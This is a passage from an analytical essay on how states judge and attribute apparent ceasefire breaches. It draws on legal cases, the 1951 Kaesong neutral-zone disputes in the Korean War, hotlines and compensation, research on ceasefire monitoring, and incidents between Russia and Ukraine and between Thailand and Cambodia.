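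William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, objected that the law of self-defence doesn't require an attack to be aimed at a particular state. His objection is persuasive for mines in a shipping lane. Whoever lays them accepts that they will sink whichever ship comes first, and it would be strange if not caring which ship they sank made him safer from a lawful reply. The Court's test makes more sense for a truce between two enemies. If one of them is hit by a missile that the other meant for a third country, the hit is little evidence of whether the other still wants the truce.

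The Court accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but found that the American attacks had not been necessary. The United States had complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. It had also attacked one of them only as a "target of opportunity". Iran still won no damages, because the judges found that the attacks had not interfered with trade protected by its 1955 treaty with the United States.

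### Does an honest mistake excuse the reply?

In October 1914, while Germany and Portugal were at peace, Portuguese soldiers at the Angolan post of Naulilaa killed three Germans in a confrontation caused partly by a poor interpreter. Germany treated the deaths as an outrage and attacked several Portuguese posts. Arbitrators ruled in 1928 that these attacks were not lawful reprisals. The killings had resulted from a misunderstanding, so Portugal had committed no violation that could justify reprisals. Germany had also made no prior demand, and its attacks were out of all proportion to the incident.

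The International Law Commission takes a similar view of countermeasures, the peaceful equivalent of reprisals. It wrote in its 2001 commentary that a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may be responsible if the assessment is wrong. The ICJ also left little room for error in Oil Platforms. The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" for decisions made in good faith, but the Court answered that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective".

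Other parts of the law do excuse reasonable mistakes. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to detonate a bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly, and with good reason, believed what they were told. It still ruled against Britain, by ten votes to nine, because the authorities had planned the operation badly.

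Governments have claimed the same excuse in war. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States maintained that the ship had acted in self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

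Compensation is a sensible compromise when a government attacks because of a reasonable mistake. It spares an honest government the label of aggressor without leaving innocent victims to bear the loss. The International Law Commission's articles leave open the possibility of compensation even when a state has a valid excuse. Those who would excuse such mistakes entirely can argue that a government can only act on what it knows, and that a law condemning reasonable errors would be impossible to obey. But the airliner's passengers had done nothing wrong, and neither had their government by letting it fly. If a reasonable belief made an attack fully lawful, two governments could also misread each other and fight a war in which neither broke the law.

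A government that orders a reprisal by mistake has a much weaker excuse than a ship's captain who has minutes to decide whether an aircraft is attacking. The government must first try other measures, which gives it time to check the facts. Germany had about two months between the deaths at Naulilaa and its main attack on the post.

### Can a commander use a judge's standard?

Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes the law as commanders apply it during operations from the law as outside reviewers apply it afterwards. He warns that the two are diverging, and that civilian casualties alone don't prove that anyone aimed at civilians. Judges see the damage and sometimes the enemy's files, but a commander has to decide on the information reasonably available at the time, as Britain noted in its statement on the Protocol.

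Some judges have considered how the situation looked to the commander at the time. General Lothar Rendulic laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, but they didn't. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him. His case concerned military necessity and one man's guilt, so it doesn't show that a state may carry out a reprisal for a violation that never took place.

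A court can also leave a case undecided without putting anyone at immediate risk, as the ICJ did when it found the evidence against Iran insufficient. But a government that holds back for lack of proof may suffer another attack, and it may be unable to publish its best evidence without revealing how it listens to the enemy. Bosnia could not obtain Serbia's full minutes in 14 years of litigation, so it would be unreasonable to expect a government to have "fully conclusive" proof of an order from Tehran within a day.

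A commander seldom needs that proof within hours. Troops under fire in a war may shoot at the guns that are firing at them, whatever the gunners intended and whoever gave the order. The government, not the commander, decides on a reprisal against something the law protects, and it must warn the enemy first. Strikes on military targets after a truce are harder to classify because they can look like self-defence or punishment.

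The United States attacked Iran in June 2026 over the Apache helicopter. Investigators knew within a day that an Iranian drone had hit it, but not whether anyone had aimed the drone. Under the reasoning in Oil Platforms, that uncertainty would weaken a claim of self-defence based on the helicopter alone. The United States could answer that armed drones in a shipping lane endangered everyone there, or that the April ceasefire had not ended the armed conflict, so it needed no new justification to strike radars. Lawyers disagree about whether a ceasefire by itself restores the ban on force.

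## Can enemies make breaches easier to attribute?

The enemy holds much of the evidence that a planner needs after an apparent breach, but enemies who want a limit to last can agree beforehand to share some of it. North Korea and China tried this during the Korean War with the UN Command, the American-led force fighting for South Korea. They tried it in the area around Kaesong, where the two sides began armistice talks in July 1951. By late August the two sides were accusing each other of ambush and forgery, and the talks had stopped.

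### The rules at Kaesong

The two sides agreed on a neutral zone with a five-mile radius, centred on a traffic circle in the town. They would commit no hostile act there and would keep out all troops except military police. Nobody could station armed men within half a mile of the conference house, according to a US Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *Point and Counterpoint*.

Clear lines let both sides recognise a breach, but not the reason for it. On 4 August a fully armed company of Chinese troops marched past the UN delegation's house. North Korea and China admitted it and said the troops had taken a wrong route. General Matthew Ridgway, who led the UN Command, suspected either intimidation or gross carelessness. The talks stopped for five days while he obtained an explanation and a promise that it would not happen again.

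A wide buffer can make it easier to tell whether a breach was deliberate. Suppose that one lost aircrew in ten strays more than two miles off course, but only one in a hundred strays more than five. If pilots must stay five miles from the conference house instead of two, accidental flights over it become ten times rarer. A flight that still reaches the house is then ten times stronger evidence of intent, as long as the wider buffer does not deter deliberate intruders. But a large zone produces more trivial intrusions at its edges. The UN Command later asked to shrink the zone to 3,000 yards to reduce the area where incidents could occur.

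The rules did not say whether the zone included the air above it. Liaison officers discussed a ban on military flights in mid-August, and North Korea and China treated it as settled. The UN Command replied in a letter, which appears in Ridgway's telegrams, *Lot 55D128*, that neither delegation had ratified the ban. North Korea and China counted 139 flights over the zone in the first eight days of September. They considered every flight a violation, but the UN Command's reading of the rules allowed them.

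The UN Command promised not to attack convoys supplying the North Korean and Chinese delegation if they carried white markings and it knew their time and route. A pilot cannot see whether a lorry with a white flag is carrying supplies for the delegation or ammunition for the front, so he depends on the other side to tell him. North Korea and China complained several times that aircraft had strafed marked lorries, but they had not announced the journeys, and the UN Command refused responsibility. If they had given notice, the UN Command could not have claimed that it didn't know about the convoys.

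### What joint inquiries could settle

The UN Command answered the main accusations of August and September as follows:

| Date | Accusation | UN Command's answer | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Ambush of a Chinese patrol | Partisans did it | Joint inquiry and positions of its own units |
| 22 August | Bombing of Kaesong | The enemy staged it | Joint inspection at night and air force records |
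| 29 August | Flare over the zone | No UN aircraft was there | Aircraft positions and photographs |
| 30 August | Killing of two patrolmen | Probably partisans | Positions of its own units |
| 1 September | Second bombing | No UN aircraft could have done it | Its own inquiry |
| 10 September | Strafing of houses | Admitted | Joint inquiry, then its own |

At dawn on 19 August, armed men ambushed a Chinese military police patrol in the zone and killed its leader, Yao Ching-hsiang. That morning, officers from both sides inspected the site together, examined the body and some spent American cartridges, and questioned villagers and the surviving patrolmen. Both sides accepted that the ambush had taken place but disagreed about who was responsible. According to People's China's *Documents on the Cease-Fire and Armistice Negotiations in Korea (III)* (1951), a supplement to a Beijing magazine, one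 woman had seen uniformed South Korean troops leaving the area. The UN Command said none of its units had been nearby. It blamed partisans who supported South Korea but acted on their own, because other witnesses had described attackers in civilian clothes whom they had seen before.

The cartridges hardly helped identify the attackers, because such partisans would probably have carried American weapons too. In private, Mao (1951), in *Ciphered Telegram No. 23256, Mao Zedong to Cde. Filippov [Stalin]*, described the attackers as enemy troops in civilian clothes, whereas the published Chinese account put most of them in uniform. Civilian clothes fit the partisan explanation better, although soldiers can wear them as a disguise.

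After the killings of 30 August, North Korea and China did not ask for a joint inquiry. In a letter that Ridgway sent to Washington, the UN Command complained that they had also taken more than 11 hours to report the attack, despite a continuous telephone link. The letter said that no UN troops had been within 500 yards of the site. That is a short walk, so a unit's position could not prove that none of its soldiers took part.

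### The bombing of 22 August

Late on 22 August, North Korea and China reported that an aircraft had attacked Kaesong near their delegation's quarters. Two American colonels, Kinney and Murray, inspected the site in darkness and rain. They saw small holes, pieces of riveted aircraft metal and a little low-grade petrol jelly, but no damage to buildings or crops. Murray thought a charge about as strong as a hand grenade could have made one of the holes. United Nations Command called the whole incident staged in a press release, *A document issued on 23 August 1951* (1951).

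The two sides interpreted almost all the other evidence differently too. A Chinese soldier said he had seen the aircraft. Kinney took him to mean that its headlights were on, which no UN pilot would have allowed on a raid. Three journalists working on the Chinese side wrote that the soldier had mentioned only two lights, and one of the journalists suggested that these could have come from the exhausts. Radar had detected an unidentified aircraft west of Kaesong that evening. The UN Command hinted that the other side had sent it to make a fake attack convincing. North Korea and China replied that the UN Command controlled the skies and would have intercepted any aircraft that wasn't its own.

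The UN Command was most suspicious of how quickly the other side responded. Within two and a half hours of the reported attack, the North Korean liaison officer, Colonel Chang, read out a prepared statement calling off the talks. The UN Command understood him to be stopping all meetings from then on, and argued that he could have done this so quickly only if a high-level decision had been taken in advance. But in the version that People's China printed, he cancelled only the meetings of 23 August, which his chief delegate could have decided alone.

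Kinney asked Chang to leave the fragments in place until daylight, but Chang had them collected for analysis. Each side then blamed the other for the lack of a second visit. North Korea and China invited the Americans back on 27 August, but Ridgway refused the invitation. By then, North Korea and China had raised their count from nine bombs to 17, on ground that only they controlled. The officers would have had less to argue about if the rules had required both sides to guard the site overnight and divide the fragments between them.

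Mao also told Stalin that an enemy aircraft had dropped nine bombs, the number his officers had shown the Americans on the first night. This is some evidence that he had not ordered a fake attack himself, since he had little reason to deceive his main ally about it. But his officers may have deceived him, or he may have wanted Stalin's support for suspending the talks. He considered whether South Korea's secret service had plotted the attack, and rejected the idea that South Korea could have sent an aircraft without American consent. He did not mention the possibility that a lost pilot was responsible, though one attacked the same town two weeks later.

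### The strafing that the UN Command admitted

At 1.35 am on 10 September an aircraft machine-gunned houses near the conference site. North Korea and China reported it within an hour, and a UN team under Colonel Darrow arrived that morning. People's China's *Documents on the Cease-Fire and Armistice Negotiations in Korea (IV)* (1951) reports 42 bullet marks. Darrow thought the bullets had struck at too shallow an angle to come from an aircraft, and suggested that somebody might have fired from a roof. He would not draw a conclusion until he had seen the radar reports.

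The UN Command's investigation then established that an aircraft of its 3rd Bomb Group had strafed Kaesong after the pilot made a navigational error. Its chief delegate, Vice Admiral Turner Joy, apologised on 11 September. The joint visit had shown that somebody had fired on the houses, but the UN Command had to investigate its own air force to find out who. North Korea and China could not have done that, and they had to take the pilot's explanation on trust.

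Darrow's mistake is a reason to be less sure of Kinney's verdict on the August bombing, because Kinney too had dismissed what he was shown. The UN Command's admission should also make its denials somewhat more believable, since it had looked for evidence against itself and published the result. The attack it admitted to had hurt nobody, but in October it also accepted responsibility when a pilot clearing his guns over the zone killed a 12-year-old boy and wounded his two-year-old brother.

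In a telegram sent at about the time of the strafing, Ridgway complained that each inquiry taught the enemy to make its fabrications more technically accurate, and he proposed ending the zone's immunity from attack. He had a point, because if an inspector explains that a real napalm bomb would have scorched the ground, a forger learns to burn some grass next time. Inspectors can limit this problem by keeping some of their tests secret, but the other side will then find it harder to accept their conclusions.

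On 19 September the North Korean and Chinese commanders cited the UN Command's regret and proposed resuming the talks at once, though they still blamed the Command for the earlier incidents. According to Korean War Online, there were already signs that they wanted to return to the talks, so the apology may only have given them an opportunity.

### New rules, and the monitors Stalin refused

The liaison officers signed new rules on 22 October that moved the talks to Panmunjom, a village that both sides would guard, and reduced the zone around Kaesong to a radius of three miles. The UN Command agreed to put up a searchlight and barrage balloons so that pilots could recognise the site. Both sides accepted that an aircraft might fly over the conference area because of weather or technical trouble, without hostile intent, and that the UN Command was not responsible for partisans outside its control.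 Talks resumed three days later, and Korean War Online records that the delegates left the investigation of incidents to the liaison officers.

Because of these exceptions, each side had to treat fewer innocent events as breaches. But a side that wanted to cheat now also knew which excuses to use. The UN Command, for example, could secretly send partisans into the zone and deny responsibility, so the other side needed evidence of who controlled them.

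A neutral witness might have resolved some of the disputes. In August, Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, suggested that neutral countries send monitors to Kaesong, and Mao passed the idea on to Stalin. In *CC Politburo decision with approved message from Stalin to Mao Zedong*, Stalin (1951) rejected it because the Americans would think that the Chinese and North Koreans needed an armistice more than they did. Mao agreed in *Ciphered Telegram No. 23397* (1951). Stalin accepted Mao's account of American provocation, so he was not trying to hide an incident he knew was fake. But if the Americans had proposed monitors and been refused, they might easily have taken the refusal as a sign of guilt. Enemies can avoid this problem by agreeing on monitors before the first incident, when neither side has anything to explain.

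### Hotlines and compensation

A hotline lets a government hear the enemy's explanation before deciding how to respond. The timing of a call can also be evidence. A government that reports its own stray missile before the victim has identified it gives up a chance to escape blame. An enemy that attacked on purpose would seldom do that unless it knew the victim would trace the missile anyway.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India publicly acknowledged the launch only two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three officers. If the missile had been armed and had hit a base, Pakistan's commanders would have had to respond without being told that the launch was an accident, which might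 have reassured them.

Compensation can also help to show intent. If both sides agree in advance to pay for damage without admitting intent, a government can admit an accident with little political damage, and refusing to pay becomes more suspicious. But a payment suggests innocence only if it is larger than the benefit of the breach. The United States gained almost nothing from its border errors of 1950, so its offer to pay for them suggested that they were accidental. A government whose "stray" bombs had destroyed an enemy headquarters would willingly pay for damage to nearby houses even if it had bombed the headquarters deliberately.

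### Which terms make ceasefires last?

In *Peace Time*, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested whether such arrangements lengthen ceasefires. She studied a few dozen ceasefires from wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace still holding at a given time will then break down, and can include ceasefires that had not yet failed when the data ended. She allowed for other influences on how long peace lasts, such as the decisiveness of the victory, the destructiveness of the war and the two sides' relative strength.

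Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions for settling disputes and explicit guarantees from other countries all helped. Fortna found that governments usually put more into peace building when peace is hardest to keep, so a simple comparison would make these terms look less useful than they are. The comparison would overstate their effect if enemies instead signed strong agreements mainly when they already expected peace.

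A demilitarised zone makes intruders easier to recognise, but it also makes a surprise attack harder, and Fortna's results do not show how much of the benefit comes from better attribution. She asked why peace had held between the two Koreas and often failed between India and Pakistan. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a buffer zone and a joint commission, but American troops also stayed in South Korea, and their presence may have done more to prevent another war than investigating breaches did.

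### How monitors can encourage breaches

Supporters of monitoring expect it to deter violations, because a side that breaks a truce is more likely to be caught and punished. Verjee (2025), in *Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring*, argues that even credible monitors may give a side a reason to break a truce. A report of a violation shows an audience what that side is willing and able to do. People are more likely to believe a neutral report than a commander's own boast, so a commander who wants to look defiant to his rivals or supporters might fire because monitors are watching.

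That article presents a theory but does not test it. Verjee also used archives and the experiences of more than 100 monitors, and found evidence in Kosovo and South Sudan that monitors' reports gave the parties chances to show both compliance and defiance. His dissertation, *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, also covers Sri Lanka and Ukraine. This work shows that monitoring can backfire, but not how often. It is consistent with Fortna's findings, because peacekeepers and commissions can help on average and still provoke some attacks. Most of Verjee's cases also involve rebels or separatists, who may have more to gain from an audience than the governments in Fortna's data.

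A gunner who fires in front of monitors may want to impress his own side and have no interest in a wider war, even though the shot looks deliberate. Monitors can reduce his reward by reporting privately to both commands first, but private reports put less pressure on a government that is cheating.

Monitors often cannot establish who is responsible for a breach. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the earlier ceasefire in eastern Ukraine until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its inability to attribute violations was one of its main weaknesses. PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) says that monitors are better at building confidence and keeping the two sides in contact than at policing violations, and that monitoring may make things worse if the parties don't support it. However, The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* finds that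 credible monitoring does make parties respect ceasefires more, provided that its design fits the politics of the conflict.

### The pause on energy strikes, spring 2025

Russia and Ukraine tried a mutual limit in 2025 with hardly any of these arrangements and no appointed monitors. On 18 March, after a call with President Trump, Vladimir Putin agreed to a 30-day halt to attacks on energy facilities. Ukraine accepted the idea the next day. Russia counted the 30 days from 18 March, but Ukraine counted from 25 March, when the United States announced the results of talks with both sides in Saudi Arabia. A strike on a power station on 20 March would therefore have been a breach under Russia's start date but not Ukraine's.

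On 21 March a fire broke out at a gas metering station near Sudzha, in the Russian region of Kursk, where the two armies were fighting. Russia said that retreating Ukrainian troops had blown it up. Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of shelling the station to discredit Ukraine. A neutral expert could probably have told a demolition charge from an artillery shell, but could not have worked there safely during the fighting. The two governments then accused each other of repeated violations, and Russia let the pause expire in April.

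Monitors might have helped more at power stations far from the front than at power lines near it. A long-range missile that hits a distant station was almost certainly fired on orders, so an inspector who identified the missile would have largely established whether the breach was deliberate. An artillery shell that cuts a power line near the trenches could have been aimed at the line, aimed at soldiers beside it, or fired by a battery that did not know about the pause.

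### New mines or old ones?

Thailand and Cambodia had observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional organisation, in November 2025, when a mine maimed a Thai soldier and Thailand suspended their truce. The fighting in July had killed at least 48 people, and mines had severely injured at least seven Thai soldiers since mid-July, according to The Star's *ASEAN to conduct on-site probe of landmine incident that derailed Thai-Cambodian truce* (2025). Cambodia's military said the mine was an old, abandoned device, which was plausible because armies had mined the border region for decades.

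Thai experts found fragments of a Soviet-designed PMN-2 mine and three live ones around the crater. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that Cambodia must have laid them, because Thailand had no mines of that type. This argument is sound only if the mines were newly laid, since PMN-2s from Cambodia's earlier wars remain in the ground. The ASEAN team in Thailand therefore inspected the soil and other conditions at the site and concluded that the mines had been laid recently, according to the Thai Public Relations Department's *AOT-Thailand Verifies that Landmine in Sisaket Was Newly Planted* (2025). The team also verified the position of each mine, according to the department's *Summary of Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation on 26 November 2025* (2025).

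Thailand's military announced the finding, but Malaysia's foreign minister had already given the same account, which makes it stronger than an accusation from Thailand alone. The finding makes Cambodia's explanation that the mine was old unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether somebody laid the mine before the October truce. In another case on the same border, Thai authorities said that four PMN-2 mines on a patrol route dated from shortly before a peace agreement, according to Pattaya Mail's *ASEAN observers probe Cambodian landmines found along Thai border*.

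The announcement came on 24 November, 12 days after the two armies had exchanged fire and blamed each other for shooting first. The observers could have worked out when the mines were laid much faster if they had known what was in the ground when the truce began. If both armies had handed over their minefield maps, and a joint team had searched the patrol routes and recorded the date, any mine later found on a cleared path would have been laid after that date. Cambodia could still have blamed a disobedient soldier, but it could not have said the mine was left over from an earlier war.
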